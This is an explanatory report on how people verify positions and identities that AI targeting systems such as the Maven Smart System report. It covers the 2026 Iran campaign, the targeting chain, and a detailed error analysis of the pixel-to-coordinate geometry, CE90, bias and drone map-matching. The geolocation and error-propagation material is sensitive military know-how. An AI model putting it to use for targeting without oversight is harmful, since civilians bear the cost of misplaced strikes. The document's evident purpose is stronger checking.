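# Human verification of AI-generated targets and positions in military systems

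## What AI targeting systems report and who checks it

An AI targeting system is software that finds, classifies, locates or ranks possible targets and passes them to people for a decision. Armed forces wanted such software because their sensors collected far more than their staff could look at. Project Maven, the best-known American programme, began in 2017 with drone video. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had put more cameras in the air than there were trained analysts to watch them, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The software marked vehicles and people in the footage so that analysts knew where to look first. Such systems now also supply coordinates, propose objects for attack, pair them with weapons and rank them by importance.

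The US government says people still make the decisions. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN's Lyngaas quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators in 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. But a person who relies on a machine's report to decide needs a way to verify it, which means checking against evidence that the reported target is at the stated place and is a lawful military target.

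### Is it there, and is it what the report says?

In its manual on joint targeting, the US Department of Defense (2018) distinguishes a target's position from its identity. Location is a physical characteristic, which the senses or a sensor can detect. What an object does for the enemy, and whether it is still doing it, are functional characteristics. The department warns that these are often hard to discern and that staff have to infer them from known facts.

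A record that someone "verified the target" is incomplete unless it states whether they checked the position, the identity or both. Suppose an AI system reports a mobile missile launcher beside a farm road and gives its coordinate. If the launcher is real but the coordinate is 80 metres too far east, on the farmhouse, an analyst who studies the vehicle in the image will correctly confirm that it is a launcher, and a missile guided to that coordinate will hit the house. If the coordinate is accurate to two metres but the vehicle is a lorry carrying irrigation pipe, a specialist who measures the point again will correctly confirm the position, and the missile will hit the lorry.

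The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 looks like an identity error of this sort. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the building had stood inside a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

### What appears on the screen

AI targeting systems produce several kinds of output, and a reviewer may meet any of them.

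| Output | What the user sees | What must be true for it to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A box around part of an image | There is a real object of interest inside the box |
| Label with confidence score | A class name, such as "towed artillery", and a number | The object belongs to that class (the number is the model's own score and need not equal the chance of being right) |
| Coordinate | Latitude and longitude, often with elevation | The object stands at that point on the ground |
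| Track | A symbol moving across a map | All the sightings behind the symbol are of one object, and it is now about where the symbol is |
| Target nomination | An entry proposing the object for attack | The object is where and what the entry states, and attacking it would be lawful and useful |
| Ranked list | Nominations in order, sometimes with a weapon beside each | Every entry is sound, and the order reflects what matters to the commander |

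The lower rows of the table depend on the upper ones. An officer reading a ranked list sees a name, a place and a priority, but not the box that started the process unless they open the underlying image. A mistaken label looks no more doubtful in the lower rows than in the upper ones, and may even look more official.

Reports about people depend on longer chains of inference. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is a fictional walk-through by Airwars, a group critical of military AI, based on technologies that it describes as already in use. In the story, software gives a man named Christo a risk score of seven out of ten, and the army treats anyone at seven or above as a member of the opposing force. The score is based on two Facebook posts, the share of his online contacts who belong to that force, six phone calls and three trips near a base. His phone's location also places him inside a watched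 area, but even an accurate location would not support the score.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven now has many parts, and the one most users see is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that gathers the outputs of other systems on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. The sources include satellite pictures, drone video, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Before the platform existed, analysts consulted several unconnected systems, including paper printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting the data and 3 percent analysing it.

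Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around potential targets on the screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones (places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack), according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A blue outline can appear only around a place that someone has entered in the data, so its absence is weak evidence that forces are allowed to attack a building.

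A user can use the same screen to pick a detected target, see which aircraft or launchers are near enough to attack it, compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon official in charge of the platform, has said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study of how the Army developed the platform, describes that manual process as full of openings for error, so removing it helps accuracy. But this probably also eliminates a check, since a person who retypes a target has to read it.

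Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. Anthropic's Claude has supplied this function on the military's classified networks. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, credits such models with two things: they let analysts put questions in ordinary language, including questions about what the enemy intends, and they can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. Commanders can also ask for target lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and after an attack the software can go through the damage reports and draw up new lists within minutes, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes. This changes what a reviewer has to do. One look at an image may settle whether a box is around a truck. A sentence summarising a thousand boxes has no such image, and the reviewer can test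 it only by going back to the detections underneath. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over limits on the use of its models, and has signed up other companies, so the model behind these functions may change. The functions are likely to stay.)

Analysts are responsible for reviewing and validating the labels at set points, and the platform lets them do this quickly. Mande and Allen conclude that the platform can speed up decisions without any sacrifice of rigour, but the figures they offer measure only output and don't show how often the labels were correct. An official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had multiplied that speed by another five. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn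 on more than 2,000.

### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose the target is a towed artillery piece in a field. The sequence below follows the practice of the XVIII Airborne Corps, as described by Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, one of its targeting officers, in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. The roles that the article leaves out come from US Air Force doctrine.

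A satellite takes an optical or radar image. Algorithms search the whole frame, find a gun and label it, and the detection appears in Maven for the entire staff at once. The imagery analyst sees the picture with the detection marked on it and accepts or rejects it. Developers also receive the verdict and use it to improve the model. This analyst is the only person in the chain whose job is to look at the picture.

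The next person to check is the targeteer, a specialist in analysing targets and working out how to attack them. In the corps, a field artillery intelligence officer shares this work. The targeteer sees an entry with a type, a place and a time, and compares it with three documents the commander has already approved. The High Payoff Target List names the kinds of object whose loss would help most. The Target Selection Standards set how accurate and recent a report must be before anyone acts on it. The Attack Guidance Matrix covers how and when to attack each kind of target.

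The corps calls this comparison "vetting and validation", though a decoy gun could match all three of the commander's documents. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* uses "vetting" for a more demanding exercise, in which the national intelligence agencies verify the information and analysis behind a target. Validation then determines whether the target still matters to the enemy and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. Anyone who finds "vetted" in a log should therefore ask whether somebody tested the intelligence or only confirmed that towed guns were on the list.

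The military lawyer, or judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own limits on when it may fire. Lawyers generally work from the staff's description of the target, its surroundings and the expected harm to civilians. If the staff mistakenly describe a clinic as a command post, the legal advice can be useless even if its reasoning is sound.

The commander sees the target on a prioritised list, with options for striking it, and approves or refuses. The commander remains responsible for the attack, whatever software the staff used.

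Maven then passes the approved target to the Army's fire-control software or publishes it as a track over a military data link. In a January 2023 exercise, an artillery brigade in Nevada fired live on targets it had received through the fire-control software, and a B-52 bomber dropped live bombs in North Carolina after receiving a track through an air operations centre. More recently, the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, described a rocket-launcher unit that received targeting data through Maven while it loaded onto and deployed from a transport aircraft. A rocket crew fires from too far away to see the target, but it sees a coordinate, an elevation and instructions for the fuse.

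The U.S. Air Force requires units that carry out attacks to make sure their targeting information is valid and accurate, which may include verifying coordinates. Its more detailed list of figures to check, including impact points, elevations and dive angles, applies when direct electronic transfer is impossible or fails. This approach made sense when the main worry was a mistyped digit. But a successful transfer preserves any error already in the coordinates, and the crew has little to compare them with.

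### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

How long these steps take depends on when the target turned up. Deliberate targeting is planned in advance. In the US Air Force, planning normally looks 72 to 96 hours ahead and ends in an air tasking order, the document that assigns a day's missions. Usually five such orders are at different stages at once. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late for the day's order, and the Air Force describes its timeline as much more compressed. Air Force doctrine also includes a warning that staff caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing".

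The line between deliberate and dynamic targeting is not always clear. The Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate with fixed targets and dynamic with mobile ones. A staff may watch an ordinary building for weeks and attack it only once a particular person or piece of equipment arrives. The Field Artillery Association's *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* describes a case in which planners had selected a target, but an unassigned sensor found it and an unassigned weapon struck it. US manuals do not specify whether that counts as deliberate or dynamic targeting.

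It helps a reviewer to know how much time there was and which fact was in doubt. In three days, someone can order fresh imagery, have a specialist measure the point's coordinates and consult an agency that knows the site, but in a few minutes they can only look at what is already on the screen. The most urgent targets, such as mobile ballistic missiles, are in the Department of Defense's phrase "normally known but not located", meaning that their identity is agreed but their location is uncertain. For a building that has been on file for ten years, the location is usually known and the doubt is about what the building is.

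AI shortens both processes. The corps reports cutting the life of a target from days to minutes. In the January 2023 exercise, it showed that the special review for politically or otherwise sensitive targets, which can go up to the president or the defence secretary, could be completed within two hours.

### Advice to a person, or a weapon that chooses for itself

Maven is a decision-support system that advises people, and a person must act before anything launches. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Other advisory systems include Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which classify people and objects, and Britain's ASGARD, a prototype that British forces tried out in Estonia in 2025.

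An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) lists Ukraine's Saker Scout, Russia's Lancet and Israel's Harpy as examples of autonomous weapons that use AI in critical functions. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives on what it finds. The recognition software in such a weapon may closely resemble the software that draws boxes around objects for an analyst. But a person using an advisory system can examine the particular object before the attack, whereas the checking for an autonomous weapon has to happen earlier, when someone tests the software and decides where and when the weapon may attack and what kinds of object.

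Verification of individual targets therefore applies to advisory systems, but calling a system "advisory" does not guarantee that anyone verifies its targets. In the Airwars story, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against Christo, skips the rest of it and confirms the score, so formally a human made the decision. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Lyngaas notes that it leaves open what counts as appropriate.

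### The scale of use in 2026

Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, is the largest known use of an AI targeting system. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven existed. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

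Checking targets may have been harder after the opening day, even though that day has the most striking number. A staff starting a war can use targets it prepared in advance, when it had time to examine each one. Later, a larger share is likely to be targets that sensors found during the fighting. These dynamic targets leave the least time for checking. General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, said the system he helped build there could "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours".

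The number of Maven users also grew, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That same year, responsibility for the platform moved from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces the military's maps and imagery analysis, to the Pentagon's AI office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office. In November the Pentagon would not confirm who was directing the Maven Smart System programme (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

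All these totals count targets that Maven helped to strike. They do not distinguish targets first marked by a yellow box on an image from those that had been in a database for years, and the two kinds are prone to different errors.

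## How a sensor reading becomes a coordinate and where the errors enter

When an AI targeting system draws a box around an object in an aerial picture, the box marks only the object's position in the picture. Software then calculates the latitude, longitude and elevation from the picture and several other measurements, all of them slightly wrong. The distance between the reported position and the true one is the target location error. The model's confidence score does not measure this error, so a detection with a score of 0.99 can have a coordinate that is 60 metres off.

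Crews could once tolerate errors of that size. The *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) explains that coordinates were previously used only to bring an aircraft into the right area. If a weapon flies to the coordinate itself and nobody sees the target on the way, the coordinate's error becomes part of the miss distance.

### From pixel to ground

Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, set out the calculation for a small drone that spots a person. The same steps apply to a larger aircraft:

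1. Take the pixel at the centre of the box.
2. Look up the aircraft's position and attitude (how it was tilted and which way it was heading) at the moment the camera took the frame.
3. Look up how the camera was turned relative to the aircraft.
4. Combine these into the camera's position and orientation in the world.
5. Draw a line from the camera through the pixel until it meets a terrain model, which is a stored grid of ground elevations.
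6. Read off the latitude, longitude and elevation of the meeting point.

The camera's focal length is enough to convert a pixel's position into an angle. If the focal length is f pixels and the target is p pixels from the centre of the image, the line of sight to the target is at an angle of arctan(p / f) to the camera's axis. One of the group's software tests used an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 74-degree field of view, which makes f about 1,274 pixels. A target 270 pixels below the centre was therefore 12 degrees below the axis.

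The whole calculation fits in one line:

T = C + s · A · B · v

T is the target's position and C is the camera's. The vector v is the direction of the line of sight through the target's pixel, measured in the camera's frame. B rotates v into the frame of the navigation unit, the package of gyroscopes and accelerometers that measures attitude, and A rotates the result into a direction relative to the Earth. The distance along the line of sight is s. A single picture gives a direction but no distance, so the software extends the line until it meets the terrain model. A laser rangefinder measures s directly, so no terrain model is needed. Over flat ground, s is the slant range R = H / sin θ, where H is the camera's height above the ground and θ is the depression angle, the angle between the horizontal and the line of sight.

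### What each error does to the point

A pointing error is a small angle d between the calculated line of sight and the true one. With d in radians (one degree is 0.01745), the effects over flat ground are:

- a sideways pointing error moves the point across the line of sight by R · d
- an up-or-down pointing error moves it along the line of sight by R · d / sin θ
- an elevation error h moves it along the line of sight by h / tan θ

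We divide by sin θ because the camera's line of sight meets the ground at a slant. A slight upward tilt moves the point the camera is aimed at a long way along the ground, just as a torch's spot moves when someone raises the torch towards the horizon.

Part of the pointing error comes from errors in the sensor's measured attitude. *Scene-agnostic ALS boresight self-calibration* (Brun and Skaloud, 2026) puts the limit for the best navigation units open to civilian users at about 0.003 degrees in roll and pitch, or 5 centimetres on the ground from a kilometre away. The heading error is at least twice as large. The unit can only correct it when the aircraft accelerates and turns, so it tends to grow on long straight runs. The unit also needs 15 to 20 minutes of flight to settle. Satellites need far finer pointing, because from several hundred kilometres up an error of a few millionths of a radian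 becomes an error of metres on the ground (Mundy and Theiss, 2021, *Error Propagation in Satellite Multi-image Geometry*).

The camera and the navigation unit are separate devices, so someone has to measure the angle between them, which is B in the formula. Ignoring a 3-degree misalignment would put points about 50 metres off at a distance of 1 kilometre, according to Brun and Skaloud. *Customizable Stochastic High Fidelity Model of the Sensors and Camera* (2021), a simulation of a small aircraft, gives the camera's mounting a standard error of 0.1 degrees in yaw and pitch, and assumes that calibration measures the angles to within 0.01 degrees. Calibration can also go out of date. *Geometric Correction and Mosaic Generation of Geo High Resolution Camera Images* (2024) lists heat as one source of error for a satellite camera, because it bends the structure and shifts the star sensors and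 gyroscopes relative to the camera.

An error in the aircraft's horizontal position shifts the target's calculated position by the same amount in the same direction, so an aircraft recorded 3 metres too far east puts the target 3 metres too far east. An altitude error acts like a terrain error, and it can be larger than users expect. At a Michigan farm where the terrain model put the ground at 274 to 275 metres above sea level, Russell Bernal and colleagues found that the same drone reported ground altitudes of 270, 272 and 280 metres on one day. When the recorded altitude was too low, the calculated line of sight met the ground too soon, so a person's reported position was too close to the drone.

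Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *ScalLoc* that satellite navigation can also degrade much more severely through blocked or reflected signals, jamming (interference that drowns the signal) and spoofing (false signals). Jamming may cause an aircraft to lose its satellite position and rely on its gyroscopes and accelerometers, whose error grows with time. Spoofing can be worse for a reviewer because the false position may look normal. Every target reported from that aircraft then shifts by the same distance in the same direction, so the targets still look right relative to one another.

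Terrain models also introduce errors. The American data that Russell Bernal and colleagues used have a grid spacing of 1 to 10 metres, which can miss a narrow gully or a sharp ridge. The data also leave out trees and buildings, so a target on a roof is placed where the line of sight meets the ground behind the building. An elevation error h moves the point further when the ground slopes down away from the aircraft. For a slope angle α and a depression angle θ, the displacement is h / (tan θ − tan α). At a depression angle of 30 degrees, an elevation error of 10 metres moves the point 17 metres on flat ground and 32 metres on a 15-degree downward slope.

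All of this assumes that the frame and the navigation record belong to the same instant. Suppose they are a tenth of a second apart. An aircraft flying at 70 metres a second has moved 7 metres in that time. If the camera was also swinging at 5 degrees a second, its recorded direction is half a degree wrong, which at a range of 10 kilometres is 87 metres. Most consumer drones don't put an exact time on each frame. Sánchez Morales, Kruber and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy Characterization of the Vehicle State Estimation from Aerial Imagery*, got round this by filming a light that flashed with the satellite clock, and still had an uncertainty of up to a fiftieth of a second. (A target that moves adds a further error, from the delay between the picture and the moment someone acts on it.)

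The detection model adds error through the box it draws around the object. Sánchez Morales and colleagues regard an error of one pixel on each side as realistic, even for a car seen clearly from above. The effect of a pixel error depends on the zoom. At 10 kilometres, with 1,920 pixels spread over a 30-degree view, one pixel covers 2.7 metres across the line of sight, so a box whose centre is ten pixels off moves the point 27 metres. In a 1-degree view, the same ten-pixel error moves the point less than a metre. Tall objects cause a separate problem, because the centre of the box isn't on the ground. If the centre is 3 metres up a mast and the camera looks down at 30 degrees, the calculated point lands 5 metres behind the mast.

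A coordinate also needs a datum, the reference frame from which latitude, longitude and height are measured. The same spot has different coordinates in different datums. The US Air Force guide describes this difference as often overlooked and requires conversion to a common reference before anyone uses coordinates for targeting. The Pentagon's standard is the World Geodetic System, WGS 84, and positions on older regional maps can differ from it by 100 metres or more. Satellite receivers calculate height above a mathematical ellipsoid, while many maps give height above mean sea level, and in some places the two differ by tens of metres. At a depression angle of 30 degrees, a 30-metre height error shifts the calculated target position 52 metres horizontally.

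### A worked error budget

A camera on an aircraft 5,000 metres above flat ground, pointed 30 degrees below the horizontal, has a slant range of 5,000 / sin 30°, or 10,000 metres. In this example, the pointing error is 0.1 degrees both sideways and up-and-down, the terrain error is 10 metres, and the error in the aircraft's own position is 3 metres on each axis. These errors are all standard deviations, written σ. If errors on a single axis follow a normal distribution, about 68% of them are smaller than σ.

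| Source of error | Size (one σ) | Along the line of sight | Across it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 0.1 degrees | 34.9 m | 17.5 m |
| Terrain elevation | 10 m | 17.3 m | 0 |
| Own horizontal position | 3 m per axis | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Own altitude | 3 m | 5.2 m | 0 |
| Combined | | 39.4 m | 17.7 m |

The total in the bottom row, 39.4 metres, is the square root of the sum of the squares of the errors above it. *Principles of Error Theory and Cartographic Applications* (Greenwalt and Shultz, 1962), a manual for the Air Force's map-makers, gives this rule for errors that are random and independent. Squaring gives the largest error a disproportionate effect on the total. A perfect satellite receiver would remove both own-position errors but reduce the total only to 39.0 metres. Halving the pointing error, which is the largest, would reduce it to about 25 metres.

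The result is an ellipse, more than twice as long as it is wide, with its long axis pointing at the aircraft. Software passes that shape on as a covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variances (the squares of the standard deviations), and the other entries measure how the errors on two axes vary together. Measured along and across the line of sight, the variances here are 1,554 and 314 square metres and the covariance is zero. If the aircraft is looking north-east and the software works in east and north, both variances become 934 square metres and the covariance becomes 620. A record that keeps only "31 metres east, 31 metres north" looks like a circle, so its reader can't tell that the target is much more likely to be off along the line of sight than across it. The matrix should also include height, because a terrain model that is too high makes the reported point both too high and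 too near the aircraft.

Reports usually shrink the ellipse to a single number. CE90 is the radius of the horizontal circle within which the true point lies with 90% probability, and LE90 is the equivalent vertical distance. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equal in all horizontal directions, the chance that the true point lies within a distance r is 1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²). Setting that to 0.9 gives

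CE90 = 2.146 σ

and for height, which has only one axis,

LE90 = 1.645 σ.

Both factors appear in the Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Geospatial Positioning Accuracy Standards* (1998), the US government's rules for map data. The rules assume that the map-maker has already removed systematic errors as far as possible.

The errors in the example are far from equal, so 2.146 doesn't apply directly. The committee allows averaging the two standard deviations and multiplying by 2.146, but only if the smaller is at least 0.6 times the larger. Here the ratio is 0.45. Averaging would give 61 metres, and a circle of that radius would contain the true point only about 86% of the time. The full distribution gives a CE90 between 67 and 68 metres. If the terrain model is the only source of vertical error, the LE90 is 16 metres.

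That circle covers 1.4 hectares, about two football pitches. It could contain a row of houses, a school with its playground, or a lorry park where every vehicle resembles the one in the picture. An analyst who opens a new image at the coordinate and finds a lorry hasn't shown that it is the lorry in the box. The target is outside the circle one time in ten. An error of 80 metres or more, enough to move a launcher's coordinate onto a farmhouse in the earlier example, would occur about one time in twenty.

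The viewing angle matters as much as the equipment. With the same aircraft at the same height, the CE90 falls to about 26 metres when the sensor looks down at 60 degrees, but is nearly 490 metres at 10 degrees. The depression angle and range therefore have to accompany the coordinate, because a reviewer can't judge its accuracy from knowing only which drone took the picture.

An accuracy figure is of little use without its probability level, because organisations report at different levels. The Air Force states the accuracy of map data at 90% probability, but that of many weapons as a circular error probable (CEP), the radius that holds half of the impacts. For a circular error, a CEP of 10 metres equals a CE90, the radius that holds 90%, of 18 metres. ESA, the European Space Agency, notes that a root-mean-square error corresponds to about 68% of cases on one axis but 63% for horizontal position.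 *Positional accuracy*, a page from the satellite image seller UP42, lists 6 metres for one of ICEYE's radar products and 8 metres for Umbra's, but the first figure is a root-mean-square error and the second a CE90. Converted with the committee's factor, ICEYE's 6 metres is a CE90 of at least 9, so a buyer who compared the listed figures could wrongly conclude that ICEYE's product was the more accurate.

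A NATO agreement, *Standardization within NATO on the method of expressing navigation accuracies*, acknowledges that real errors are more often elliptical than circular but favours a single number because it is simpler. A single number is reasonable for comparing equipment, but the ellipse is better for deciding whether a particular house is at risk. In the worked example, the ellipse containing 90% of the probability is about 170 metres long and 76 metres wide, and covers about 30% less ground than the circle containing the same probability.

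### Random error and bias

Greenwalt and Shultz sort errors into blunders, such as two swapped digits, systematic errors, which follow a fixed pattern, and random errors, which are as likely to fall one way as the other. A systematic error that stays constant is a bias. The distinction matters because the obvious remedy for a doubtful measurement, taking more of them, works only on random error. The average of n independent measurements has a typical error of

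√(b² + σ² / n)

where b is the bias and σ the random part. As n grows, the second term vanishes and b stays where it was.

Suppose the camera in the worked example takes 100 frames on one pass. If the 0.1 degrees is random shaking, independent from frame to frame, averaging cuts its contribution along the line of sight from 35 metres to 3.5. The total error only falls from 39 metres to about 19, because all 100 frames use the same terrain model and much the same satellite position. If the 0.1 degrees comes from a badly measured camera mount, averaging does not reduce it. The 100 coordinates sit close together around the wrong place, and someone looking at the map is likely to take the tight cluster as good evidence.

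Many errors fall between these cases because they change slowly, so neighbouring frames share part of them. If the errors in every pair of measurements have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cannot reduce the error below about 71% of a single measurement's error. Software that treats such frames as independent will report a CE90 that is too small.

A look from another direction is worth more than extra frames from the same one. Mundy and Theiss describe the standard calculation for several satellite images. Start with the covariance of each satellite's position and attitude, and work out the errors these cause in the images. The inverse of that covariance is a weight matrix W, which gives the better-measured lines of sight more influence. Then

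P = (BᵀWB)⁻¹

is the covariance of the ground point, where B now stands for how much the point's place in each image changes as the point moves. Applied to the worked example, a second view at right angles to the first lets the software cross the two lines of sight and do without the terrain model. The CE90 falls from 67 metres to about 36, provided the two pointing errors are independent. When Mundy and Theiss compared the predictions of their own version of the method with laser surveys of the ground, the errors stayed within the predicted bounds about as often as they should. They also warn that if the satellites' own position and pointing data are biased, the whole surface model shifts.

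Viewing the target from another direction also exposes some biases. If the terrain model is 10 metres too high, a view from the south puts the target 17 metres too far south and a view from the north puts it 17 metres too far north, so the two reports disagree by 35 metres. Comparing views can reveal a misaligned camera in a similar way. Brun and Skaloud calibrate an airborne laser scanner by matching points between three or four overlapping strips of ground. They caution that simpler calibrations can absorb a steady attitude error into the alignment angle. Such a correction fits the flight that produced it but may be wrong for the next. A false satellite position or a wrong datum shifts the target the same way from every direction, so two views affected by it will agree and both be wrong. Detecting this error requires a comparison with an independent reference, such as a surveyed landmark.

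Russell Bernal and colleagues found that one of their checks could not detect errors in a drone's recorded altitude. They told the drone to point its camera at a given coordinate, then used the software to calculate the coordinate at the centre of the picture. When the recorded altitude was wrong, the camera pointed at a different piece of ground, but the software still returned the original coordinate because the same error entered both calculations and cancelled out. They could see the discrepancy only in the pictures.

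### What the decimal places mean

Coordinates on a screen often have six decimal places because of how the software stores and prints numbers. The sixth decimal of a degree of latitude is 11 centimetres on the ground, so a reader can easily assume the position was measured more finely than it was. In the worked example, the CE90 is 67 metres. The third decimal place is worth 111 metres and the fourth 11, so the fourth is already doubtful and the fifth and sixth carry no information about where the target is.

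One simulated test by Russell Bernal and colleagues produced a latitude with 14 decimal places, a resolution of about a millionth of a millimetre. The drone was 14 metres higher than a target some 150 metres away, so an elevation error of one metre would have moved the calculated position by about 11 metres. In flights with real drones, the coordinate at the centre of the picture differed from the one the group had requested by 1.5 metres on average and about 4.2 metres at most. On a day when the navigation satellites were badly placed, some of the coordinates the group calculated for detected people were wrong by more than 10 metres.

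The US Air Force guide distinguishes precision, how closely repeated measurements agree, from accuracy, how close they are to the truth. It calls for coordinates in a format that can express a tenth of a foot, with the accuracy stated alongside, and adds that the format doesn't mean the position is accurate to a tenth of a foot. An analyst might measure an object in an image to within 6 inches although its position on the Earth is known only to within 100 feet. The finer measurement helps in working out the object's length but not in hitting it.

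Comparing two coordinates by eye is also risky because a degree of longitude covers less distance nearer the poles. One arcsecond of longitude (1/3,600 of a degree) is about 30 metres at the equator and 15 at 60 degrees north, according to *Target Location Error (TLE)*, a US Air Force Academy teaching page. Its method is to convert both positions into metres from the centre of the Earth, subtract one from the other, and convert the difference into north, east and down distances. The horizontal error is then √(north² + east²). A gap of 30 millionths of a degree in latitude and 20 in longitude comes to 3.8 metres at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

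### Locating a drone by matching its pictures to a map

If satellite navigation fails, software can estimate where a drone is by matching images from its camera to a satellite map stored on board. This gives the camera's position, C in the formula, but the position of any target still depends on all the other steps.

The simplest way to locate a drone from its picture is to cut the map into square tiles and find the tile that looks most like the picture. The accuracy depends on how closely the tiles are spaced. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset built from Google Earth with tiles 64 metres wide, so a method that answers with the centre of the correct tile can still be 45 metres off. The paper's model compares the picture with four neighbouring tiles and estimates the drone's heading and a position between the tiles. Its errors were smaller than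 those of tile matching. The drone pictures also came from Google Earth, so they leave out much of what goes wrong on a real flight.

Zhang and colleagues used 216 real flights over Changsha, China, by day and night, with a heat-sensing camera pointed down at an angle from heights of 150 to 250 metres. Each method started from a known position and had to track the drone from there.

| Method | Uses elevation data | Median error | Mean error |
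|---|---|---|---|
| ScalLoc (the group's own) | No | 12.7 m | 27 m |
| OrthoLoC | Yes | 10.4 m | 523 m |
| SCC-Loc | Yes | 15.4 m | 567 m |
| OrthoTrack | Yes | 17.9 m | 234 m |
| DROID-SLAM (follows motion only, no map) | No | 48.7 m | 72 m |

OrthoLoC has the best median error in the table and nearly the worst mean. Half of its errors were under about 10 metres, but when it failed it could be off by kilometres. The usual formulas don't work for errors like these. Greenwalt and Shultz list the rarity of extremely large errors as a property of random errors, and the factor 2.146 depends on it. If the errors followed a bell curve, a median of 10.4 metres would imply a CE90 of about 19 metres, but on straight flights OrthoLoC came within 20 metres in only 49% of frames. ScalLoc was much better at avoiding very large errors, but it was still more than 20 metres off in 31% of all frames.

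The long tail comes largely from blunders, in which the software matches the picture to the wrong place. Water, repeated patterns and featureless ground can all cause this, and a method that carries its position forward from frame to frame carries the mistake forward too. ScalLoc tests each match before using it by checking how many points agree, how well they fit and how widely they spread over the picture. Without this test, its mean error rose from 27 metres to 77 and its median error from 13 to 46. The spread matters because a small error in closely spaced points can shift other parts of the picture a long way. Sánchez Morales and colleagues calculated that, for a drone hovering at 50 metres, misplacing two reference points by a pixel moves a far corner by 8 centimetres if the points are in opposite corners of the picture, but can move it by 125 metres if they are one pixel apart.

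Conditions such as darkness affect the largest errors more than the typical error. Over countryside, ScalLoc's median error was slightly lower at night (14.7 metres) than by day (15.6 metres), but its mean error doubled from 20 metres by day to 40 at night. An operator who tried it on a few night flights might well not see any of the large errors.

Even a correct match includes the map's own error. UP42 lists satellite images with a CE90 under 5 metres from one supplier, under 20 from another, and between 25 and 100 from a third. Replacing the 3-metre error of the satellite position in the worked example with ScalLoc's median error raises the target's error along the line of sight only from 39 metres to about 41, because pointing error is still the largest part. If a failed match puts the drone's calculated position 500 metres off, the target's is also 500 metres off, but a CE90 calculated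 from the method's typical error would still be around 70 metres.

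## Checking a reported coordinate

A coordinate reaches the reviewer as a finished number, although everything that made it accurate or inaccurate happened earlier, in the aircraft and the software. To check it, the reviewer has to find out where it came from and then compare it with a second position. There are six steps:

1. Find out which sensor and which method produced the coordinate.
2. Read the stated error and its probability level.
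3. Confirm the datum and the format.
4. Measure the point again from an independent source.
5. Compare the two positions, allowing for the errors in both.
6. Accept the coordinate, refuse it or ask for more evidence.

A reviewer should be able to read a complete record in only a few minutes. A new measurement usually requires another specialist, so in dynamic targeting the reviewer may have to rely on whatever second position is already on file.

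### Reading the record

Knowing the source of a coordinate tells the reviewer which errors to expect. A coordinate from a drone camera depends heavily on the pointing angle and the terrain model. A soldier's target locator gets the soldier's own position from satellite navigation, measures the range to the target with a laser and the angles with a compass and a tilt sensor, and calculates the target's position from these, according to *Close Air Support* (2014; revised in 2019), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on air attacks near friendly troops. The locator's coordinate is therefore wrong if the soldier's position is wrong, and badly wrong if someone reads out the soldier's position instead of the target's.

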